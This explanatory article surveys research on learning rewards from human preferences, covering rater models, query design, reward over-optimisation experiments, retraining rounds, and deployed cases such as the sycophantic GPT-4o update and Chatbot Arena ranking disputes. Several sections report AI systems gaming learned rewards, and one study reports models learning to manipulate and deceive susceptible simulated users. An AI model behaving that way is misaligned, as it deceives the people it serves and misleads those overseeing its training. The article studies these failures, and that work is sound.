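Suppose a delivery van loses 1 point per move and gains 50 on arrival, so a position ten moves from its destination is worth 40. In one clip, the van starts there and drives two moves towards the destination. It collects −2 and ends at a position worth 42, so the shortfall is 40 − (−2 + 42) = 0. In a second clip, it drives two moves away. It also collects −2 but ends at a position worth 38, so the shortfall is 4. A model based on reward collected predicts an even split between the clips. A model that applies the logistic function to the difference in shortfalls predicts that 98% of people will choose the first clip.

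To test this, the researchers recruited people online and taught them to drive such a van around a grid, with the rewards expressed in dollars. After filtering, the data contained 1,812 preferences from 50 people. Even among pairs of clips with the same difference in collected reward, people tended to prefer the clip that left the van in a better position. The shortfall model also predicted their answers better and led to better policies.

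The choice of queries also affected the results of this study. Knox and colleagues gathered a second batch of comparisons solely to help the model based on accumulated reward. Without that batch, the policies that model produced did worse than moving at random.

The researchers removed anyone who scored poorly on a comprehension test or preferred to hit a sheep, so these results come from people who understood the task. The shortfall model also assumes that raters can recognise the best action, which is less likely in an unfamiliar task. It still did better on this grid, where the researchers had deliberately made the best route hard to see.

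*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) notes that many methods trained on real human answers still assume that people judge by reward collected. If people instead judge by how far behavior falls short of the best possible, these methods learn how good each action is compared with the best one, and treat that as a reward. The distinction mostly disappears for a chatbot when raters compare single responses, but it could matter for systems that carry out long tasks.

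### Fitting the rater to the model

Developers could get people to answer in the way the model assumes, instead of changing the model to suit people. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried three ways of doing this with the delivery van. They displayed each clip's reward or shortfall next to it, trained people to calculate one of these, or reworded the question. In the wording experiment, the control group saw "Which path do you prefer?". Others saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", to encourage judging by reward collected, or "Which path reflects better decision-making?", to encourage judging by shortfall.

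| Intervention | Intended basis for judging | People (intervention / control) | Did answers fit it better? | Was the learned reward better? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display the number | Reward collected | 39 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Display the number | Shortfall | 43 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Train on the same task | Reward collected | 10 / 10 | Yes | No |
| Train on the same task | Shortfall | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
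| Train, then switch to a new task | Reward collected | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Train, then switch to a new task | Shortfall | 10 / 10 | No | Yes |
| Reword the question | Reward collected | 9 / 9 | Slightly | Yes |
| Reword the question | Shortfall | 9 / 9 | Not significantly | Yes |

The last column is based on the researchers' reading of performance curves, not on a significance test. Displaying the numbers is only a proof of concept, because a program that could calculate them would not need to learn the reward.

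The training results also contain some evidence of fatigue. People who learned to calculate the shortfall and then had to learn a new task reported more trouble concentrating than those who had learned to add up rewards. The researchers suspect this is why the training did not carry over. But the control group already judged largely by shortfall, which left less room for improvement.

Rewording the question can have unintended effects. In a version with tunnels that moved the van to a random exit, ten people were asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?". The researchers wanted them to consider the reward collected and where the van ended up, including the effects of luck. The new wording did not shift answers significantly towards those outcomes, but it did shift them towards judging the quality of the decisions.

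It is debatable whether such interventions remove error or shape the preference. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say the interventions change only how people use their reward function to answer, not the reward function itself. This is a reasonable description of the experiments, since everyone had learned the same scoring rules beforehand. The two effects are harder to separate when people bring their own goals. Someone asked about outcomes will prefer a winning lottery ticket to no ticket, while someone asked about decisions may prefer not to have bought one. Both answers can be sincere and correct, and the error occurs when a developer reads an answer about outcomes as approval of the decision.

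Better agreement with the model does not guarantee a good learned reward either. When people trained to add up rewards answered queries about the same task, their answers fitted the assumption better than the control group's, but the learned reward was poor. The researchers attribute this to partial identifiability. A developer who checked only how well the model predicted people's answers would have counted the training as a success.

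### Choosing the form of the question

A rater could also approve a single action, correct it, or demonstrate a better one. *Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback* (2026) lets the system choose among these forms of feedback. The system groups similar situations and asks more often about groups where its predictions have been wrong. It then picks a form based on how informative that form has been, how likely the person is to respond, and how much effort it takes, with a bonus for forms it has seldom used.

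The form of a query can change what the program records, even if the person's opinion stays the same. In this system, someone who merely disapproves of an action cannot say how bad it is, so the program records the harm as severe. Someone who ranks two safe actions has to pick one, and the program marks the other as unacceptable.

In the user study, 30 people taught a robot arm to deliver a soft toy and a rigid box without hitting obstacles. Each person tried four methods. The table gives averages, with standard errors for the penalties.

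| Situations the robot asked about | Form of feedback | Penalty for collisions | Workload (1–7) | Perceived competence (1–9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen adaptively | Chosen adaptively | 3.8 ± 1.2 | 2.34 | 7.04 |
| Chosen by an earlier method | Chosen by the same method | 5.0 ± 0.0 | 2.64 | 6.68 |
| Chosen adaptively | Demonstrations only | 10.5 ± 0.4 | 2.56 | 5.88 |
| Chosen at random | Chosen adaptively | 11.6 ± 1.6 | 2.26 | 5.88 |

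The adaptive method clearly did better than using only demonstrations or asking about random situations. It beat the earlier method by only about one standard error, and the paper reports no significance test for the penalties. The paper also claims a lower workload, but the only significant difference in workload was between asking about random situations and the earlier method. The choice of situations to ask about seems to have mattered at least as much as the form of the queries.

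### Larger samples and people's own goals

Crowdsourcing is one way to recruit more than a few dozen participants. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) built *Uni-RLHF*, a platform that lets many people label clips at once and offers several rules for selecting clips, including random choice, disagreement between reward models, and a preference for the policy's recent behaviour. They had crowd workers label data for 30 tasks and filtered the answers twice to remove unreliable ones. Policies trained using these labels were competitive with those trained on carefully hand-written rewards.

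Yuan and colleagues treat random selection as the standard baseline, citing simulations in which it often matched active selection. Their public datasets let other researchers train on answers from real people without recruiting anyone. But researchers cannot fully test a new selection rule on stored answers, because the rule may select pairs that nobody has labelled.

The laboratory studies were also short. The session with the robot arm lasted about an hour, and participants in the van experiments judged at most 50 pairs, whereas a commercial labelling contract can run for weeks. Several of the studies randomised or balanced the order of queries or conditions. This stops order from favouring one method but doesn't measure how order affects people's answers.

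The most basic difficulty is knowing what people want. In the studies with the van, the mug and the delivery arm, the researchers decided what counted as good behaviour and taught it to the participants. This gave the researchers a correct answer to check against, but it tested how well people can convey an assigned goal. Bıyık and colleagues let participants express their own preferences, so they had to judge success by asking participants which of two resulting behaviours they liked better. A rater who overlooks a flaw when answering the queries may well overlook it again when judging the result.

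## Experiments that retrain the reward model in rounds

When a policy learns to exploit a reward model, the natural remedy is to have raters judge the policy's new outputs, add their judgments to the data and retrain the reward model. Testing whether repeated rounds fix the reward model is hard with human raters, because nobody can measure the true quality of thousands of responses at every stage of training. Researchers therefore replace the raters with a large reward model, known as the gold reward, and treat its scores as the truth.

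### A stand-in for the truth

Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds of this experiment. Each round had four steps:

1. The current policy writes two responses to each of 1,000 instructions.
2. The gold reward, a model with 7 billion parameters, picks the better response in each pair.
3. A much smaller reward model, with 70 million parameters, learns from these choices.
4. A policy with 410 million parameters trains on the small model's scores for 6,000 steps.

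The next round begins with new responses from the trained policy. Every 300 steps, the researchers scored the policy on 2,000 unseen instructions with both reward models to see when the scores diverged. They ran nearly every setting with eight random seeds.

Like other simulated raters, the gold reward is a limited substitute for people, because its preferences never contradict one another and don't change with fatigue or in response to the policy.

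A less obvious problem is that the gold reward is itself a learned model. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, built one for creative writing from pairs of stories on Reddit. It picked the story with more votes in 79% of new pairs. But people wrote those stories, and the researchers caution that this agreement may not carry over to stories written by a trained policy. If a policy exploits a fault that the gold reward and the small reward model share, both scores rise and the experiment records an improvement. Such experiments could therefore understate how much quality is lost.

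### When more training makes things worse

Over-optimisation means training so hard on a reward model that the learned reward rises while true quality falls. Random errors in the learned reward are not enough to cause it. Suppose a response's learned reward is its true quality plus an independent error, where quality and error are both normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Responses with a learned reward of 4 then have an average true quality of 2, and those with a learned reward of 6 have an average of 3. True quality rises only half as fast as the learned reward, but it still rises. It falls only if errors dominate among the highest learned rewards, as in the example from Gans where the worst response had the highest learned reward.

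Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect in 2022, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They tracked how far a policy had moved from its starting model, using KL divergence, and found that the gold reward first rises roughly with the square root of this distance, then levels off or falls. One method they studied was best-of-N selection, in which the starting model writes N responses and the reward model picks one. They fitted its curve with

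gain in gold reward = d(α − βd), where d = √KL.

Here α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how fast exploitation cancels the improvement. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain peaks at 1 when d = 2 and falls back to zero at d = 4. The peak corresponds to picking the best of about 150 responses. Larger reward models and more comparisons both reduced over-optimisation, but Gao and his co-authors found no simple rule for how the amount of data affects it.

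In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons labeled by a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters. For each reward model, they tried best-of-N selection with N up to 8,192 and recorded the highest gold reward it reached before any decline. This peak grew roughly in proportion to √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest model, this proposed formula accounted for 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for growth in proportion to √M. A plain logarithm accounted for 99.0%, so the results are stronger evidence of slow growth than of this exact formula.

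The supporting theory treats training as a choice among responses whose qualities are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviation σ. M comparisons can involve at most 2M responses, and the data contain no information about the rest. If every response suits the prompt, the gain over an average response is therefore at most

σ√(2 log(1 + 2M)).

This ceiling is 3.9σ for a thousand comparisons and 5.4σ for a million, so a thousand times as much data raises it by only 38%. The gain is also at most σ√(2K), where K is the KL divergence from the starting model. A developer should therefore let K grow as data accumulate, but only in proportion to the logarithm of M, because a larger K risks over-optimisation for no expected benefit.

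The ceiling assumes that queries are chosen without any knowledge of the rewards. Querying a trained policy breaks this assumption because its responses are already better than average, so retraining in rounds might do better than the ceiling allows. Aouad and colleagues leave this case, human raters, and full policy training to future work.

A reward model that does better on a fixed test doesn't necessarily delay the decline. Raychev and colleagues trained language models to write stories with online DPO, using judges trained to imitate the gold reward's choices. On a fixed set of stories, judges that reasoned in writing before choosing agreed with the gold reward more often than judges that answered immediately. Yet policies trained with the judges that answered immediately reached higher peak gold ratings in seven of eight matched comparisons.

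In one run with a reasoning judge, the policy's gold rating rose to 803 Elo points and then fell to 501. On the usual Elo scale, the policy at its peak would beat the later version about 85% of the time. A judge of the same size without special training agreed with the gold reward on only 60% of pairs, compared with 83% for the trained judge. Yet the policy trained with this weaker judge had a higher rating, 542, at the same late stage.

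The ranking of the two kinds of judge depends on this gold reward. The judges that answer immediately may share some of its preferences, because it also answers immediately and had the same kind of training. A small follow-up with a different evaluator was inconclusive. But the fall from 803 to 501 doesn't depend on comparing the two kinds of judge, because it happened within a single run, with a judge that was never trained on the policy's new stories.

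### Four rounds of retraining

In the experiment by Wolf and colleagues, the policy severely over-optimised the learned reward in the first round. Its average gold score dropped below zero once its KL divergence from the starting model passed about 200. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original model kept positive gold scores even at that divergence, and the gap between the learned and gold rewards had narrowed.

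The researchers tried three ways of using earlier comparisons: keeping them all, keeping only the newest 1,000, or drawing a fixed-size sample from every round. Keeping them all gave the best gold scores and was already ahead in the second round. Part of the advantage came from having more data, since the reward model had 4,000 comparisons by the fourth round.

The version that kept only the newest comparisons better isolates the benefit of fresh queries. Its reward model had no more data in the fourth round than in the first, and its policy restarted from the same original model, yet it avoided the collapse. The main difference from the first round was that a trained policy had written the responses in the data. The same number of comparisons therefore seems more useful when the responses resemble those the policy will produce as it trains, though this setting had only four seeds.

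Old comparisons probably also help by preventing earlier exploits from returning. If the first policy raises its score by padding its responses and the second doesn't pad, the newest data contain few padded responses. A reward model trained only on those data might start to reward padding again.

Combining the reward models from different rounds helped less than combining the data from those rounds. Averaging the models' scores or weights did about as well as using the latest model alone. With larger reward models of 160 million parameters, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score worked much better, and did almost as well as keeping all the data.

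The weights each round's policy started from mattered more. Restarting from the original model was the most reliable option. When training continued from the previous round's policy, the policy over-optimised again in the second round and never recovered. Its average gold score was no higher than zero in the third and fourth rounds. The researchers attribute this to a loss of entropy, which left the policy's responses too uniform for further training to change them much. When each round started from a blend of the old starting weights and the newly trained ones, scores improved steadily on average, but the worst runs did not recover.

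Restarting the policy each round removes the bad behaviors it learned but keeps the comparisons that revealed them. However, the policy then has to relearn whatever it did well in the previous round.

Gains levelled off after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after four rounds in every setting. The researchers also compared the whole distributions of learned and gold rewards, since an average can hide large errors in a few high-scoring responses. In each round, the distributions became more alike as the policy's responses approached those in the data, then diverged again as its responses moved beyond them. Each refit corrected the learned reward for the kinds of response the previous policy had produced, but the new policy then went on to produce different kinds.

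The experiment used small models and a very weak penalty for drifting from the starting model, which makes over-optimisation easy to produce. It is good evidence that new comparisons can repair a faulty reward, but it doesn't show how many rounds a commercial chatbot would need.

### When both responses share a bias

Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, tested nearly the same procedure on a different problem. They kept all the comparisons and restarted from the original model, whose better responses also tended to show an irrelevant habit, such as overusing a particular word. They created this association deliberately and leave open whether it arises in ordinary training.

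A language model, GPT-4.1, ranked four responses to each prompt, and the best and worst became a pair in the data. When two responses had similar content, GPT-4.1 ranked the one without the habit higher 79% of the time. But responses with the habit were usually better in other ways, so it kept ranking them higher overall. In a survey, 20 people also picked the best and worst responses, and their choices showed the same pattern.

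Each later round added comparisons for 2,560 new prompts, using responses from the best policy of the previous round. In the second and third rounds, the habit spread much as it had in the first, towards 100% of responses. It spread more slowly in the fourth round. The fifth round largely suppressed it, but the policy's win rate against the original model also rose more slowly in that round.

| Which response in the pair has the habit | Round 1 | Round 3 | Round 5 |
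|---|---|---|---|
| Only the winner | 41.21% | 22.48% | 16.88% |
| Both | 3.12% | 49.69% | 64.52% |
| Neither | 55.55% | 27.77% | 18.56% |
| Only the loser | 0.12% | 0.06% | 0.04% |

Hahm and colleagues attribute the suppression to the falling share of pairs in which only the winner has the habit. But the dataset grew from 5,120 to 15,360 pairs, so the number of such pairs rose from about 2,110 to about 2,590. The number in which only the loser has the habit stayed at about six, so more than 10,000 new comparisons added almost no direct evidence against the habit.

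Most of the new pairs could not provide any. Write the learned reward as q + wh, where q is the quality that the reward model perceives, h is 1 if the response has the habit and 0 otherwise, and w is the reward for the habit. The predicted chance that x beats y is

σ(q(x) − q(y) + w[h(x) − h(y)]).

If both responses have the habit, the term with w is zero. The prediction is the same whether the habit is worth 10 points or −10, so the rater's answer contains no direct information about w.

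These uninformative pairs become more common as the habit spreads. If a policy shows the habit in a share s of its responses to a prompt, two random responses differ in it with probability

2s(1 − s).

The chance that two randomly picked responses differ in whether they have the habit is 50% when half of all responses have it, 2% when 99% do, and zero when all do. Comparing the best and worst of four responses produces more of these contrasts than comparing a random pair, but still none when all four have the habit.

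Pairs in which both answers have the habit can help indirectly, which may explain the fifth round. A pair in which only the winner has the habit pushes w up by the probability that the reward model had given to the other answer. At w = 0, this is 50% if the model scores the two answers as equal in quality, but only 5% if it scores the winner 3 points higher. The habit can't explain the result when both answers have it, so thousands of such pairs may train the model to recognise quality and thereby reduce the push on w. But the push never becomes negative, so pairs that share the habit do not train the model to penalise it.

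The drop in quality probably comes from the same association. The policy restarts from a model whose best responses usually show the habit, so training it to avoid the habit also steers it away from many of the best responses.

Further tests confirmed that the association between the habit and quality was responsible. Best-of-N selection did not make the habit more common when responses with and without it were about equally good. When the better responses tended to have the habit, it became more common, even under four independently trained reward models that scored responses without the habit above otherwise similar ones with it. Refitting a reward model can't fix this by itself, because selection still favored the better responses and no good ones without the habit were available.

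### What drifts when models do the judging

In some versions of the cycle, no person answers the new queries. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) followed a 7-billion-parameter language model through four such rounds. Training began with 10,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback. The study treats these as human preferences, although a language model labeled them. Each round added 5,000 new prompts, with two responses to each from the current model. One standard method chose the preferred response using the model's own implicit reward, and another used a separate, fixed reward model.

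To detect drift, the researchers had GPT-4o identify which qualities seemed to take priority in each response, such as clarity or format in style and depth or creativity in content. With both standard methods, the mix of priorities moved away from the initial model's over the rounds.

On AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares responses to general instructions with GPT-4's and adjusts for length, the initial model won 9.9% of the time. After four rounds, the self-judging method reached 14.2% and the other method 13.1%. But Kim and colleagues also tested whether each model's implicit reward agreed with human judgements of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Both methods declined markedly on honesty and harmlessness, which a developer tracking only the win rate would have missed. The self-judging method ended with an average of 43.7% across the three, which is worse than guessing. Its responses also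 grew from about 1,400 characters to 2,400.

Their correction keeps the original mix of priorities. A classifier predicts which features matter for each new prompt, and the program adjusts these predictions so that the overall proportions match those in the original comparisons. For example, depth was the main priority for content in 65% of the original comparisons. The classifier alone would have assigned it to 82% of new prompts, and the adjustment reduced this to 61%. The program turns the assigned features into written instructions, which the language model follows when generating responses.

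With this method, agreement with human judgements rose from 47% to 73% on harmlessness and from 63% to 81% on honesty over the four rounds. The AlpacaEval win rate reached 15.2%, and responses averaged about 1,200 characters. Over three runs, the win rate averaged 14.6%, a modest gain over the self-judging method's 13.2%. The adjustment seems to matter, since the classifier without it reached only 12.5%.

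The honesty and harmlessness scores measure how the model ranks other people's text, so they do not show whether its own answers became more or less honest. The method also preserves whatever mix the original comparisons contained, good or bad, as the fixed reference data does in the theory of changing preferences.

### Approval from simulated users

User ratings raise a further problem, because a policy may be able to influence the people who rate it. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and others, 2024) trained language models for several rounds on approval from simulated users, some of whom gave good ratings when a model manipulated them. The models learned to manipulate those users, even when they made up only 2% of the total, while behaving appropriately with the rest.

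More feedback from the same users would not correct this behaviour, because the susceptible users reward it. Average ratings would barely reveal it, because it affects so few conversations. The researchers also tried adding safety training and using another model to filter out bad responses. These measures helped in some settings and backfired in others.

The users were language models whose weaknesses the researchers had chosen, so the study shows that training can find and exploit such weaknesses but doesn't measure how common they are among real users. The general concern about user approval became more practical in 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering GPT-4o update.

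### When another round helps

New queries can correct a fault if they include responses with and without it, and if the judge prefers the ones without. Both conditions held in the experiment by Wolf and colleagues. The policies exploited the small reward model in ways that the gold reward scored low, and the next round's comparisons exposed the exploits. In the experiment by Hahm and colleagues, responses with the habit almost never lost a comparison, so the early rounds could not correct it.

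The reward model also has to be able to represent the correction, and keeping old comparisons in the data helps the correction last. Queries have to continue too, or the policy will move into behaviour that nobody has judged, as happened in Pong when they stopped early.

When a policy has settled on one kind of response, its responses hardly differ, which makes the reward model harder to correct. Developers could then have raters compare its responses with those of an earlier policy. If the new policy pads its answers and raters dislike padding, they will prefer the older responses, and the next reward model can learn to score padding lower.

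But this could backfire when a habit is correlated with quality. In the experiment by Hahm and colleagues, only about a fifth of the original model's responses had the habit, so about four fifths of such pairs would contain the missing contrast between a response with the habit and one without it. But the responses without the habit would usually be worse for other reasons, and when they lost, the reward model would learn to reward the habit even more. The useful queries in this case are pairs of equally good responses that differ only in the habit. The policy may never produce such pairs, so someone has to suspect the habit and write them.

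Even well-matched pairs of responses need an independent judge. A model that labels its own responses can reinforce its existing preferences, and a susceptible user may sincerely approve of a misleading answer. In those cases, developers need judgments from someone who doesn't share the model's preferences or the user's susceptibility, such as an expert who can check the claims.

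## What deployed systems show

Companies that run chatbots also retrain their reward models in rounds, using human judgments. Most of what outsiders know about the results comes from the companies' own reports.

### Weekly rounds at Anthropic and Meta

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early case at the AI company Anthropic. Crowdworkers chatted with a 52-billion-parameter language model and chose the more helpful of two responses at each turn. The first 44,000 comparisons used responses from a model that had not yet learned from any comparisons. For the next 52,000, a reward model picked the responses, usually from 16 candidates. The last 22,000 used responses from RLHF-trained models, which the researchers replaced about once a week for five weeks.

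Crowdworkers preferred the models that had learned from all three batches. This alone is weak evidence for fresh queries, because those models had more data and the researchers suspect that the crowdworkers also improved during the project. The researchers therefore ran another comparison with equal amounts of data and the same training settings, which they present as support for weekly updates.

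The form of the queries seems to have mattered too. To study harmful behaviour, Bai and colleagues asked crowdworkers to provoke it and pick the more harmful response, which then continued the conversation. This explored bad behaviour thoroughly, but they believe it made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless. They advise others to have raters pick the better response, but they had not yet collected such data, so the advice was untested.

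The reward model also failed on responses unlike those in its training data, all of which language models had written. It strongly preferred a fluent but inaccurate explanation of US presidential elections, written by the researchers, to an honest admission of ignorance. New queries could correct this mistake only if raters noticed the inaccuracies, and the study's crowdworkers often preferred responses with broken web links.

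In another test, Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half, fitted a reward model to each half, and trained a policy against one of the models. The two models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the model used for training scored the policy higher. This gap is a sign of over-optimisation, measured here with human data instead of a gold reward. It probably understates the over-optimisation, because any mistake the crowdworkers made consistently would raise both scores.

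*Llama 2* (2023) describes a larger operation, in which Meta collected more than a million comparisons in 14 weekly batches. As the models improved, raters marked a growing share of pairs as nearly equal or said they were unsure. Meta's explanation is that two equally good responses are hard to choose between. That is plausible, but raters would also hesitate if the newer responses shared the same faults, and a count of near-ties doesn't show which explanation is right.

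Outsiders can't check how the choice of queries affected Claude or Llama 2. *RLHF Workflow* (2024), a guide to repeated training for open-source developers, notes that the data and training details behind both models are not fully accessible. Without them, outsiders can't rerun the training with randomly chosen queries and compare the results.

### Fifteen versions of a social chatbot

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent system in more detail: the AI characters people can chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta developed 15 versions and began releasing them to the public in July 2024. In each cycle, the developers sampled recent conversations, asked trained annotators to compare responses, fitted Bradley–Terry reward models to their comparisons, and trained the next version.

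The developers state many of their rules for choosing what to compare. A program removes prompts that nearly repeat others. No character may account for more than 3% of the conversations, and at least 10% must be opening turns. They also filter pairs by how much the two responses differ in length and number of emojis, so that the reward model doesn't learn to reward such superficial features.

Like the pairs that shared an irrelevant habit, pairs of equally long responses chosen under that last rule contain no direct evidence about whether length is good or bad. If later training makes responses longer, the reward model has little basis for giving them lower scores.

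Meta tested eight of the public versions in A/B tests, which give randomly chosen users a new model and compare their behaviour with that of users on the existing one. Over seven days, seven of the eight increased both the breadth of users' engagement, by up to 8.8%, and its depth, by up to 19.4%. Instruction violations also fell from 26.6% to 5.8% over the project.

The A/B tests are controlled experiments with real users, but they compare whole models. The data, the reward model and the training can all change between versions, so the tests can't show that the choice of queries caused a gain. A week of engagement also doesn't establish that the conversations were good for the users.

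Nie and colleagues found the public's reactions noisy even after extensive filtering, so they made the annotators' comparisons the main reward. Of the reactions they tried to predict, they kept two, a thumbs-up and whether the user continues the conversation. They used these predictions to select training examples and regard using them in reinforcement learning as an open question.

### The GPT-4o update

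OpenAI had used the public's ratings more directly in an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. It finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

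In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. In a longer account published on 2 May 2025, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI wrote that the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of these changes was an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

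OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately. A made-up example shows how that can happen. Suppose a flattering response scores 1 point lower than a frank one on the primary signal and 3 points higher on users' ratings, and that the ratings have weight w in the total. The flattering response's lead is then

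3w − (1 − w) = 4w − 1,

which is positive once w exceeds 0.25. If three separate changes each add 0.1 to the effective weight of user approval, starting from zero, none of them alone makes flattery pay, but all three together do.

Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of test questions, generally looked good, but none of those that could affect the launch tracked sycophancy. In A/B tests, the users who tried the model seemed to like it. The results included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data as the new reward signal, so if users rate flattery highly, flattery will raise both the reward and the test results. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

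OpenAI knows directly that the ratings became part of the reward, that the tests came out well, and that the testers had doubts. It is less certain about the cause, calling its explanation an early assessment and saying only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Neither account gives the weight of the ratings or reports a version retrained without them, so readers can't tell how much of the change the ratings caused.

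The accounts also omit how many responses were rated and by whom. The developer chooses what raters see in a paid comparison, but users decide which responses to give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, so the query distribution depends on what prompts them to rate.

OpenAI promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the A/B tests look good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers and, in some cases, let volunteers try a model before launch. These measures provide judgements that don't depend on the ratings used in training. OpenAI also planned to give more weight to long-term user satisfaction, which would change the ratings themselves. Those ratings could still reward flattery, because users who come to rely on it may stay satisfied for a long time.

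### Goblins

A year later, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traced a stranger fault in more detail. It reports that the company's models had begun to fill their metaphors with goblins, gremlins and other creatures. After GPT-5.1 was released, ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 2.75 times as often as before. The "Nerdy" personality, which users could select, produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Per response, that is about 78 times the rate in the rest of ChatGPT.

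OpenAI compared training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same tasks that didn't. The reward for the Nerdy personality tended to score the outputs with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined. OpenAI applied this reward only when the model had instructions to be nerdy, yet mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without those instructions.

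OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which the reward makes creature words more common in the model's outputs, and developers then reuse those outputs as examples for the model to imitate. The company found many examples containing creature words in the data for GPT-5.5, a later model that never had the Nerdy personality but mentioned goblins even more often than its predecessor. OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause.

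This resembles the laboratory experiment in which a habit spread because it was correlated with quality, but here the habit spread through examples the model was trained to imitate, not through new queries to raters. OpenAI doesn't explain how it built the Nerdy reward, so the fault may not have come from human comparisons. The habit was also unusually easy to study, because a program can count mentions of goblins much more easily than it can count flattery.

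### Disputed rankings

Among deployed systems, Chatbot Arena has the preference data most open to inspection. People vote on pairs of answers, and the site fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes and ranks the language models by score. Each score rates a whole language model, whereas a reward model used in training rates individual responses. But the fitting method is the same, so some of the same problems can arise.

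In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on two million votes and 243 models from Chatbot Arena. Many of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the site, and they began the study after one of Cohere's models seemed to appear too rarely. In early 2025, the most frequently shown models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, while the peak for Reka, a smaller company, was 3.3%.

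The site's operators, now called Arena, replied that they show the best models more often, whoever made them, to improve users' experience. This confirms that the fitted scores influence which comparisons people make. Xing found more cycles in Arena votes than the Bradley–Terry model predicts, which suggests that voters depart from the model. If they do, the ranking can depend on how often each pair appears. Singh and colleagues want the site to favour pairs whose results are still uncertain. That would treat companies more evenly, but the ranking would still depend on how the site selects pairs.

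Singh and colleagues also object to how the site retires models. They found that 205 models had almost stopped appearing, although the site listed only 47 as retired. Retirement matters because the mix of prompts changes over time. The share in languages other than English, for example, rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. In their simulation, model B beats model D on 90% of one kind of task and 20% of another. If both kinds are equally common overall, B should win 55% of the time. But if D retires before the second kind becomes common, most of the recorded votes between them come from tasks where B wins 90%. Retiring D halfway through changed the ranking of all four simulated models. Singh and colleagues don't establish how much retirements have changed real scores.

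The fiercest dispute is over private testing, which let companies enter several unreleased versions of a model and publish only one. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4. Because scores are noisy, the highest of several is too high on average. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice and got scores of 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between.

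Arena replied that the margins of error, roughly 20 points either way, overlap. They do, but that doesn't refute the point, because two copies of one model can differ in score only by chance, and a company that publishes the better score benefits from that chance. The size of that benefit matters, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives inconsistent figures for it from its simulation, about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 from 20 in another. Arena objects that these figures depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions vary. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking as new votes arrive.

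A rough calculation supports the lower figure when the versions are equally good. After 3,000 votes, the standard error of a score is about 2/√3000 = 0.037 on the Bradley–Terry scale, or 6 points on the site's. The highest-scoring of 50 equally good versions would be rated about 14 points too high, enough to raise its expected share of votes against an equal opponent from 50% to 52%. A gain of 100 points would require versions that differ in how much voters like them, and most of the gain from choosing the best one would then be a real improvement by the site's own measure.

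Arena agreed to mark retired models and to label some scores provisional until 2,000 new votes come in after release. It also stressed that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases. The blogger Simon Willison objected that companies can still test dozens of versions and release the one that scores best.

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, asked how few votes would have to be removed to change the top-ranked model. In an older Arena dataset, removing two of the 57,477 votes was enough. In those two votes, a version of GPT-4 had lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Such unexpected results influence a Bradley–Terry fit the most, and without them this version moved from second place to first, ahead of another version of GPT-4.

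The researchers searched for the most influential votes, so removing two votes at random would almost never have this effect. The result mainly reflects how close the top two models were. In basketball, removing 17 of 109,892 games changes which team comes first. In MT-bench, a smaller test with 80 carefully written questions and expert judges, changing the top model required removing 92 of 3,355 votes. Readers of a ranking can treat two nearly tied models as equals, but a policy trained on a reward model with only a weak penalty for drifting from its starting point may switch almost completely to whichever response scores slightly higher.

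### Failures seen and not seen

Commercial systems have shown some of the failures known from theory and experiments. The table covers only the cases described here.

| Failure | Evidence from commercial systems |
|---|---|
| Users reward something other than quality | The GPT-4o update, although OpenAI's account of the cause is partly conjecture |
| A reward favours an irrelevant habit, and reused outputs spread it | The creature words, which OpenAI measured |
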